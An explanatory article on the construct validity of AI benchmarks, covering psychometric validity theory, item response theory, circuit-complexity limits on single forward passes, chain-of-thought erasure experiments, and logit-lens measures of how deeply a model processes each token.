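# Construct validity of AI benchmarks whose questions demand different internal processing

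## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure a capability?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025). A benchmark is usually named after an ability, such as reasoning or knowledge of virology, and readers take the score as a measure of that ability.

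A benchmark score is not always a safe measure of the ability the benchmark is named after. A model can recall the answer to one question, compute the answer to another in several steps and guess a third from the wording of the options, and each correct answer counts the same in the total. Psychologists faced a similar problem with human tests long before language models existed, and their concept of construct validity is the usual starting point for asking whether the total measures the intended ability. The answer matters a good deal for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a score can inform a decision to release or restrict a model.

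### Items, scores and constructs

Each scored question or task in a benchmark is an item. GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school mathematics problems, has items like this invented one: "A baker fills three trays with twelve rolls each and has five rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake?" *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes the target of GSM8K as multi-step mathematical reasoning and its scoring metric as exact match, so a model gets the point only if it answers 41. The benchmark score is the share of items the model gets right.

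Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that even taking that plain average assumes every item is equally informative about capability, and that most evaluators make this assumption without stating it.

A construct is the capability that a test's designers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast it with a criterion, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook, which anyone with the textbook can check. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding from this measured score of 75% that the system will also do well on the textbook questions requires a fairly small inference, since the two kinds of problem draw on overlapping techniques. The claim that the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning concerns a construct, and the olympiad score alone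 provides only weak support for it.

*RepBench* (2026) extracted every stated measurement target from 13,427 benchmark papers. After removing duplicates, it had 9,576 distinct concepts, which it grouped into 182 categories.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The term dates from the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was trying to decide what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the idea its classic statement. Theorists still disagree about what validity is, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three rival accounts. But there is wide support for the argument in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*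 (Messick, 1995) that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives a score, not to the test itself. The same olympiad result can therefore be good evidence for the claim about the textbook and poor evidence for the claim about expert reasoning, so a benchmark's validity has to be judged separately for each claim.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick names two standard threats to validity and holds that both occur in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out part of the construct. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, give the example of a quantitative reasoning test that contains only algebra. Bean and colleagues describe a subtler case in AI, where some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep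 the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, on which language models have performed poorly.

The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that something outside the construct raises or lowers the score. If a test of subject knowledge is written in dense prose, poor readers will score too low. Messick's examples of irrelevant easiness are unintended clues in an item's format and material that some test takers already know, such as a comprehension passage they have read before. Both can raise language models' scores too. A model's training text may contain the benchmark's own questions, which is called contamination. Bean and colleagues report that scores on GSM8K dropped significantly when researchers tried new questions of the same kind, and they think contamination is the likely reason.

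A response bias can have the same effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an experiment with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, on the faux pas test, in which a character in a story says something hurtful and the test taker has to judge what the character knew. The model did poorly on most of the related tasks but beat both humans and GPT-4 on this one. It had a fixed bias towards attributing ignorance to characters, which happened to be the right answer in every story. When the experimenters added stories that implied the character did know, the model failed to adjust. The model is too old to support conclusions about current ones, but the case shows that a model can score very high on a test that completely fails to measure the construct.

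What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick concedes that this is often contentious: skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a legitimate part of a broader construct that includes communication. Similarly, in AI benchmarks, a memorized answer inflates the score on a test of mathematical reasoning, but recall is much of what the designers of a virology knowledge test want to measure. One therefore has to say which processes the construct calls for, whether recall, multi-step computation or both, and then find out which ones the model uses.

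### How answers arise and what scores go along with

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two kinds of evidence about a test. Construct representation is evidence about which processes and knowledge produce the answers to its items. Nomothetic span is the pattern of relations between scores on the test and other measures, such as scores on related tests.

A study of number puzzles shows how researchers gather evidence of construct representation and nomothetic span. For *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) wrote software that produces series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, where the test taker supplies the next number. They built the items from five hypothesized mental operations, such as noticing that two separate series alternate within one row. If people use these operations, the ones an item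 requires should predict its difficulty. Across 570 participants, the operations accounted for 69% of the variation in difficulty. This is decent evidence of construct representation, though a different set of operations might have predicted difficulty about as well. For nomothetic span, the team compared scores on two versions of the puzzle test with scores on a separate 16-item ability test and found correlations of 0.60 and 0.66.

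Loe and colleagues observe that a test can rest on a well-supported account of its processes and still correlate weakly with other measures. Scores on general intelligence tests, by contrast, correlate strongly with many things, though scholars still disagree about what produces them.

People can also reach similar scores in different ways. *Understanding examinees’ item responses through cognitive modeling of response accuracy* (2023) reports on 748 young adults who took a 28-item spatial ability test that involved working out what a flat pattern would look like when folded into a cube. A statistical model sorted them into four groups according to which items they found hard. In one of the two groups with the highest average ability, items became harder the further the test taker had to rotate the cube mentally, as expected of people who picture the object turning. In the other, the amount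 of rotation had no significant effect of its own. This suggests that this group used another method, perhaps tracking the positions of the sides in words, but the evidence is only the pattern of right and wrong answers, since nobody observed the strategies directly.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, apply Embretson's distinction to language models that stand in for human survey respondents. They warn that a person and a model may give similar answers using quite different internal representations. This is a greater worry for models than for people, because test designers have at least some grounds for assuming that human examinees work roughly alike. The folded-cube study suggests that even this assumption can fail.

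### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks handle validity. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 articles, from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and none later than 2024, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened titles and abstracts, which left 522. After 29 experts reviewed these by hand, 445 articles remained, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially modified an old one.

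Most of these articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, although about half of the definitions concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness. Some 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, but the reviewers' standard was low enough to count a mere suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Stronger evidence was less common. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, which is about the minimum needed to discuss nomothetic span, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

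These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also does not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which probably include many in-house tests of dangerous capabilities.

In the appendix, the reviewers recorded 422 benchmarks whose scoring needs only the model's outputs and 32 whose scoring needs access to the model itself, for example to the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Scoring outputs takes few resources, and it is often the only option when a company offers a model only through an interface. But the results that designers normally publish then contain little information about how the model produced its answers, which bears directly on construct representation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data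 Releases* (2026) adds that the field's focus on overall results leaves outsiders without enough even of the item-by-item evidence they need to check an interpretation.

### What happens inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them. Each layer adjusts the numbers using information from earlier tokens, and the list after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one token, which the model adds to the text before starting another pass. If the model must immediately give a one-token answer, it has to do all the work of finding that answer within the first pass. A chain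 of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, loosens this limit because later passes can build on the partial results already written. The written reasoning does not necessarily record everything that happens in the layers.

### Three kinds of difficulty

Calling a benchmark question hard can mean several things. A one-fact question might ask for the capital of Kyrgyzstan, which is Bishkek. A two-fact question might ask for the capital of the country that hosted the 1994 Winter Olympics, which requires knowing that Norway hosted them and that its capital is Oslo. Suppose a hundred models attempt both questions and sixty answer each one correctly.

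Statistical difficulty is how hard a question is, judging by the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. The two questions are equally hard by the simplest estimate, because the same share of models answered each correctly.

Human difficulty is how hard an item is for people, measured by expert ratings, pass rates or the time people take. It depends on who those people are. The Kyrgyzstan question would be very easy for people in Almaty, a few hours' drive from Bishkek, and so would the Olympic question for people in Lillehammer, which hosted the 1994 Games. There is no particular reason for the results in either place to match the sixty out of a hundred among the models.

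Internal difficulty is the amount and kind of processing an item demands from a given model. The Bishkek question seems to require recalling one fact, and a model that fails it has probably not stored that fact firmly enough. The Oslo question draws on two facts that are each perhaps better known, and a model could have both and still fail to connect them. The processing can also differ between models. A model whose training text often mentioned Oslo alongside the 1994 Games might answer by direct association, without representing Norway as a separate step. The wording of a question therefore suggests what processing it needs but doesn't establish how a particular model answers it.

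Of the three, statistical difficulty has the most developed mathematics. Item response theory (IRT), which underlies many modern standardized tests, estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item together. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and analysts often set its zero at the average test taker. A model with ability 1, facing an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, has a success probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If ability equals difficulty, the formula gives 50% whatever the discrimination. (Jo and Wilson write the exponent with $a\theta - b$, which rescales the difficulty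 number but describes the same curves.)

Multiple-choice items need one more term, since a test taker who knows nothing can still guess. With four options the guessing floor $c$ is 25%, and the probability becomes

$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The same model on the same item now succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%. We can picture 73 of a hundred such attempts succeeding through ability and about 7 of the other 27 succeeding by luck. The guessing floor matters far more for weak models. For a model at ability −3, the formula gives 5% without guessing and 29% with it, so most of the model's right answers on such items would be lucky.

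These formulas do not represent how a model processes a question. The Bishkek and Oslo questions could have the same difficulty and discrimination, and an IRT analysis would then treat them as interchangeable. However, if success on the Oslo question tracks general ability more closely than success on the Bishkek question does, the two will differ in discrimination even though sixty models solved each. That difference would be a reason to investigate further, though it would not reveal the mechanism.

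Other statistical models do represent processes. Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, in which the analyst lists the skills each item requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. The model allows for slips, where a test taker has the skills but answers wrongly, and for guesses, where a test taker lacks them but answers correctly through luck or a shortcut. However, the list of skills usually rests on someone's judgement of what the items demand, and for language models that judgement is in doubt.

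Researchers have no agreed measure of internal difficulty. They have tried using the layer at which a model's prediction settles, the information they can read from its hidden states, and the damage caused by removing parts of the model. Jo and Wilson suggest another measure, modelled on response times in human testing. Raw response time is of little use for AI systems because it mostly reflects hardware and network load, but the number of reasoning tokens or the amount of computation might work for models that can vary how long they reason. Even then, some models write at length about everything, so the analyst has to separate that tendency from the demands of the question.

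These measures need not agree. Suppose an ordinary model answers both quiz questions without writing any reasoning tokens. It sends every token of both questions through the same number of layers. By those two measures, the Bishkek and Oslo questions take the same amount of processing per token, so any difference between them must be in what the layers do.

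## Why can two equally hard questions demand different processing?

A model could answer either the Bishkek question or the Oslo question in a single forward pass. Some other tasks, once they are long enough, can't be done in a single pass, however much training the model has had. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, offers a way to identify these tasks. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict how accurate a model can be without its chain of thought, and then tested the predictions.

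### One forward pass is a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND and OR, that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth counts the steps that must happen one after another.

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer takes as input only the output of the layer below, at the current token and earlier ones. Within one pass, information can therefore go through only as many sequential steps as there are layers. A longer prompt adds tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add steps, so a 40-layer model is limited to 40 steps per pass whether the prompt is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

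In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that constant-depth circuits can reproduce a model's forward pass if the model has a fixed number of layers and the precision of its numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. The number of gates in these circuits can grow polynomially with that length, and each gate can read any number of inputs. Some are majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible. Complexity theorists call this class of circuits TC⁰, and He and colleagues call such circuits shallow.

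Running the model a few times still leaves a constant limit on the number of sequential steps. Ten passes through 40 layers, for example, are 400 layers in sequence, however long the input is. To lift that limit, the number of passes has to grow with the input. A chain of thought can do this because the model feeds each new token back in, so a thousand tokens of reasoning can carry information through a thousand passes. A thousand filler dots could not, because their content is fixed in advance and no dot carries a result forward.

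He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it. For inputs $x$ of length $n$ with correct answers $y(x)$, it is

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d, s) = \sup_{C} \Pr\,[\,C(x) = y(x)\,]$$

where $C$ ranges over all circuits with depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$, including circuits that use random bits. A model that answers directly, or after a fixed number of tokens, is one of these circuits for some $d$ and $s$, so it cannot beat the corresponding ceiling.

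### Degrees of seriality

A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. This condition is fairly weak because the failures might be so rare that a model without a chain of thought still scores close to 100%. A task is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of inputs once the inputs are long enough. It is maximally serial if shallow circuits do no better than guessing, apart from an advantage that shrinks to nothing as inputs get longer.

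The standard example of a maximally serial task uses the group A5, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that you can make with an even number of swaps. Picture five cups in the order ABCDE. One move shifts the first three cups along by one place, with the third going to the front, and gives CABDE. Another move does the same to the last three. Making the first move and then the second gives CAEBD, but making them in the opposite order gives EABCD. Multiplying a list of elements of A5 means working out where the cups end up after a list of such moves. There are 60 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 1.7% of the time.

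A model with a chain of thought can write down the position of the cups after every move, which takes one easy step per move. Without a chain, it has to process all the moves at once, and it can't just count how often each move occurs because order matters. Adding numbers modulo 60, like minutes on a clock, also has 60 possible answers and looks similar on paper, but counting works for that task, and a shallow circuit solves it completely.

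He and colleagues use variants of the problem to illustrate each degree:

| Task | Ceiling on long lists | Degree of seriality |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 60 | 100% | Not serial |
| A5, when almost every list has at most three moves that change anything | Close to 100% | Inherently serial |
| S5, all 120 rearrangements of five objects, random lists | 1.7%, against 0.8% for guessing | Average-case serial |
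| A5, random lists | 1.7%, the same as guessing | Maximally serial |

In the S5 case, a circuit can count the moves that involve an odd number of swaps to determine whether the final arrangement is odd or even, which rules out half of the candidates. The two A5 rows are more interesting for benchmark design because they share the same task and rules and differ only in which lists the designer draws. If most of the moves do nothing, a circuit can pick out the few that matter and look up their product, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can follow a long sequence.

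### The unproved assumption

The ceilings for A5 and S5 depend on the conjecture that shallow circuits cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can (NC¹ ⊄ TC⁰). One can multiply a list from A5 in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for 128 elements, and the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the list. David Barrington showed in 1989 that multiplying in A5 is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so the conjecture amounts to saying that no shallow circuits can multiply every list from A5.

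A further argument is needed to show that the circuit not only fails on some lists but does no better than guessing on random ones. Inserting a random element followed by its inverse between each pair of neighbours in a list leaves the product unchanged, because the two cancel. Each inserted element is then merged into the neighbour beside it, and the two ends of the list are multiplied by random elements as well. The resulting list looks completely random, but anyone who knows the random elements can recover the original product from the new one. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could run it in parallel on many copies of a difficult list, each disguised this way, and work out the right answer from the pattern of its outputs. That would give a shallow circuit that solves every list, which the conjecture rules out.

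The conjecture is standard, but a proof seems far off. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) report in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* that even for circuits with only two levels of threshold gates, which generalize majority gates, the best lower bounds stayed below the square of the input length for a decade. Proving the conjecture requires lower bounds beyond every polynomial, at every constant depth. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

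### Small transformers on long lists

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 elements. Models that learned to write the running product got every A5 list right, at every length. When the experimenters replaced these models' finished chains with filler, random tokens or a template before asking for the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is what guessing would give. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer showed the same pattern, scoring 71% to 80% on 32-element lists with their chains and under 2% without them.

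Another set of models had to answer without a chain, although their training included the correct running product at every position. Models with two layers computed the product correctly for about the first 8 elements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. More layers helped, but at each depth the model failed beyond a certain length.

Models trained without a chain solved addition modulo 60 even at 128 elements, in line with the task's ceiling of 100%. However, models trained with a chain fell to chance on this task when the chain was erased, just as they did on A5. A collapse after erasure therefore shows that a particular model relied on its chain, not that the task requires one. The models also failed to learn some possible shortcuts. On a 60-element group called A₄ × ℤ₅, a shallow circuit can get everything right, but models trained without a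 chain reached only 25%.

### Erasing the chains of reasoning models

Larger models show the same dependence. He and colleagues tested Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a version of the A5 problem written in words. The prompt gave an object's starting orientation, the rotations to apply and the effect of each rotation. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% of four-rotation lists right and 29% of eight-rotation lists. With filler in place of the chain, no model got more than 3% right at any length.

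The ceiling can't explain the four-rotation result. A shallow circuit can handle four steps, and the small four-layer transformers tracked about thirty. Without a chain of thought, the Qwen3 models did equally badly on the groups whose ceiling is 100%. Presumably they had never learned to do this kind of tracking without writing out the steps.

The team then tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics benchmarks. They erased the models' finished chains of thought and forced an immediate answer. The models' accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 AIME and 0.69 on the 2025 AIME, though these figures are rough because each year's competition has only 30 problems.

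On MATH-500, between 13% and 33% of answers were still correct without the chain of thought, with the largest model, Qwen3-32B, scoring highest. On AIME, Qwen3-32B got nothing right without it. Its MATH-500 score therefore combines problems it can answer more or less at once with a larger group that it needs written reasoning to solve. The share it could answer at once may well be higher than a third, because working without written reasoning is unfamiliar to a model trained to reason at length. The modulo-60 result is a good reason for caution here.

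Two further tests suggest that, at least for these problems, the model uses the chain to reach its answer rather than settling on one before it starts to write. When the experimenters kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, it scored 13%, 33% and 60%. The answer had already appeared in the retained text for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems, so accuracy rose roughly in step with the answer's appearance. Shuffling whole sentences hardly affected accuracy, since the sentence that stated the answer survived. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain, even though the answer was still somewhere in a third or more of the scrambled chains. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its probes of models' hidden states found only a coarse signal of the final answer early in the chain, and predictions from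 that signal were worse than the answers the models gave when asked to respond directly.

### Two facts in one pass

The Oslo question needs only two steps, so no ceiling prevents a direct answer, but two steps can still be too many for a trained model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and gave them a very simple two-step question. The prompt states three people's birth years (e.g. Ann was born in 1987), then says that three other people were born in the same years (e.g. Bob was born in the same year as Ann). The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing anything first.

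Guessing among three candidate years gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing vanished when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yet they scored around 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The facts were all in the prompt, so missing knowledge cannot explain the low scores on this task. Allen-Zhu attributes them to training, writing that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". The transformers were base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may well learn the skill.

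Models that complete two steps silently appear to do them in order. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which early layers worked out the linking entity (Norway, in the Oslo question) and later layers used it to find the answer. Many failures occurred because the model identified the linking entity with too few layers left to use it. Researchers could correct some of these errors by copying the late result back into an earlier layer and rerunning the rest of the pass. A person would not have this problem, because they could take as long as they liked to think of Norway first.

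### How the same question becomes a different task

A multi-step question tests only recall if the model has memorized the answer. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, when a model combined two facts to reach an answer, researchers could find the entity linking those facts in its hidden states. The entity was missing when the model associated the question directly with the answer. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed questions open to such shortcuts. Contamination therefore changes what a question measures as well as inflating the score, and it does so differently for each model.

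The processing an item demands also depends on whether the test allows written reasoning. Suppose two items are equally hard because 60% of models know an obscure date and 60% can follow a sequence of twelve moves in one pass. If the evaluator now allows written reasoning, the sequence should become much easier, but a model that never learned the date still won't find it. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chains of thought brought large gains on mathematics and symbolic logic but little elsewhere, with negligible gains on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU. Forbidding chains of thought can therefore change which items in a benchmark are hardest, as well as lower the total score. This matters for tests of hazardous knowledge that read off an answer letter with no room for reasoning, because any item that needs several steps then becomes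 a test of what the model can do without writing them out.

Allowing a chain of thought doesn't remove the effect of length, either. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and any error makes the final answer wrong, it will finish ten steps correctly 82% of the time but fifty steps only 36% of the time. In practice, errors are less evenly spread. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tested four small open models on tasks that they could lengthen without changing the skill involved. Accuracy dropped sharply as the tasks got longer, but one or two types of error accounted for most of the decline. In a parity problem written as a story with 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. For these models, the long version was largely a test of keeping track of names, even though it looks like a test of logic.

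The processing a question demands can also change as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), finds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a question that required written reasoning from one generation of models may not require it from the next. An evaluator who showed in 2025 that a set of questions required extended reasoning would have to check again before claiming the same of a current model.

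### Why a single short question has no ceiling

The theory doesn't support labeling individual benchmark items as "serial" or "not serial". Its bounds apply to a whole family of inputs as they get longer, and they hold only once the inputs are "sufficiently large", a size the theory doesn't specify for any particular model. He and colleagues note that at any one length, a big enough circuit can be a lookup table that contains every answer. The Oslo question, for example, has one length and one answer, which a model can store.

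The theory is more useful to a designer who can write an item in several lengths. If accuracy without a chain of thought falls towards chance as the item grows, while accuracy with one holds up, the longer versions probably depend on written steps for that model. Designers can vary the length of lists of moves, sums or family relations. This is much harder with a question about how a particular virus enters a cell, because there is no obvious way to double its length and keep it the same question. For such items, an evaluator has to examine the model itself, for instance by measuring how many of its layers contribute to the answer.

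## Do harder questions use more of a model's layers?

A model runs every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard, but the layers may differ in how much they contribute. On an easy question, the early layers might already produce the answer and the later ones change little, while on a hard question the model might keep revising its prediction almost to the last layer. The number of layers that contribute substantially to the answer would then be a natural measure of internal difficulty, and an evaluator could use it to find the benchmark items that need more computation.

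Researchers have tested this on open-weight models, whose hidden states anyone can inspect. Two studies found no sign that harder tasks use more layers, but a later one with tighter control over difficulty found a modest effect in some larger models. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the teams measured depth and defined a hard question.

### The logit lens

A model normally turns its hidden state into a prediction only after the final layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. It takes the hidden state after an intermediate layer and computes a next-token prediction as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

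$$p_{t,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_{t,l})$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ when the model is about to produce token $t$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Most versions apply the model's final rescaling step before multiplying by $W_U$. The method works because each layer adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so an intermediate state is a partial sum of the final one. On the Oslo question, the lens might show a common word like "the" at layer 5, "Norway" at layer 18 and "Oslo" from layer 25 onwards.

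Predictions read from a model's early layers are often just guesses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of its final predictions. Later layers overturned almost 80% of those early guesses.

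An intermediate state may also contain the answer in a form that the output matrix cannot yet decode. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the tuned lens, a variant that trains a small correction for each layer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used the version without corrections because they wanted to know how close each state already was to a readable answer. The tuned lens instead estimates what the state will become after further processing.

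### Settling depth

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used the logit lens to measure how long a model keeps revising each token. They compare the prediction at each layer with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L} + p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many tokens. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. The settling depth of a token is the first layer at which the divergence falls to a threshold $g$ or below:

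$$c_t = \min\{\,l : D_{t,l} \le g\,\}$$

Chen and colleagues set $g$ to 0.5. They call a token a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers, which they express with a depth fraction $\rho$ of 0.85. The deep-thinking ratio of a response with $T$ tokens is the share of its tokens that meet this condition:

$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil\,\big]$$

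The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In a 36-layer model, 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, which rounds up to 31, so a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. Suppose such a model is completing "5 + 8 =" and ends up certain that the next token is "13". The lens might give these readings:

| Layer | Probability of "13" | Divergence from final prediction |
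|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.93 |
| 28 | 10% | 0.76 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 31 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 36 | 100% | 0 |

The divergence first drops below 0.5 at layer 31, so "13" is a deep-thinking token. If its probability had reached 40% one layer earlier, it would not have counted as one. When the final prediction is certain, a token settles as soon as its probability under the lens reaches about 30%, even if another token has a higher probability at that layer.

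Settling depth is also based only on the first time a prediction comes close to the final one, so a prediction that comes close at layer 12, moves away and returns at layer 33 has a settling depth of 12. Chen and colleagues' formula uses the lowest divergence reached so far, which they describe as a strict notion of settling, but using each layer's own divergence would give the same first layer to meet the threshold.

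### The deep-thinking ratio and accuracy

Chen and colleagues computed the deep-thinking ratio for eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, in two sizes and at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, which are mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers sampled 25 responses to each question, sorted them into five bins by ratio and correlated the bins with their average accuracy.

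The ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687 over all 32 combinations of model and benchmark. A measure of the model's confidence in its own output did almost as well, at 0.605. For token count the average was −0.594, so longer responses were more often wrong. The ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in two cases, both on the 2024 AIME: −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each correlation rests on only five averages, which smooth out most of the variation between individual responses, so a high correlation does not mean the ratio can reliably pick out a correct answer.

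These results count against the idea that hard questions use more layers. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so if the ratio mainly measured a question's difficulty, it should have fallen as accuracy rose. It rose instead, which suggests that it tracks something about how well a particular attempt is going.

A voting experiment supports this interpretation, because it compares attempts at the same problem. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratios, and took the most common answer. GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level scored 94.7% on the 2025 AIME this way, compared with 86.7% for a vote among the longest half of the responses. A vote among all 48 scored 92.7%, which is lower than 94.7% by less than one problem out of 30. The ratio therefore seems useful for choosing among attempts, though not much better than a vote among all of them.

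Even calling the ratio a measure of effort requires some care. Chen and colleagues print two responses by the same model to one geometry problem. The correct response had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while the incorrect one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and ended in a guess. Multiplying length by ratio gives about 710 deep-thinking tokens in the correct response and about 3,850 in the incorrect one. The incorrect response therefore had less deep revision per token but over five times as much in total.

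Repetition may be part of the reason. In a GPT-OSS-120B response that Chen and colleagues plot layer by layer, words like "and" settle early, while tokens after an equals sign settle late. The answer "13" settles late when it first appears and earlier when the model repeats it. A response that keeps restating its results would therefore have a lower ratio than a concise one, even if the model did the same calculations in both.

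The ratio also varies with the model's settings, even on the same questions. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level, its accuracy rose and its ratio fell, although its weights stayed the same. They suggest that the model spread its computation over more tokens, each needing less revision, and warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes. On the 2025 AIME, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the ratio's formula with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence changed the ratio's correlation with accuracy from 0.869 to −0.698.

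### Token count as a measure of effort

The negative correlation between length and accuracy is surprising at first, because reasoning models write more on problems that people find hard. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted how long people took on the same items, with within-task correlations averaging 0.57 across seven tasks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) repeated the comparison with two GPT-OSS models on six of those tasks and found correlations from 0.24 to 0.91. The models also wrote more for sums with three numbers than for sums with two, as expected if length increases with the amount of work.

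Question length explains some of this agreement, because long questions take people longer to read and may prompt longer answers. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the correlation between an item's length and people's response times was 0.669, so the researchers removed the effect of length before comparing people with models.

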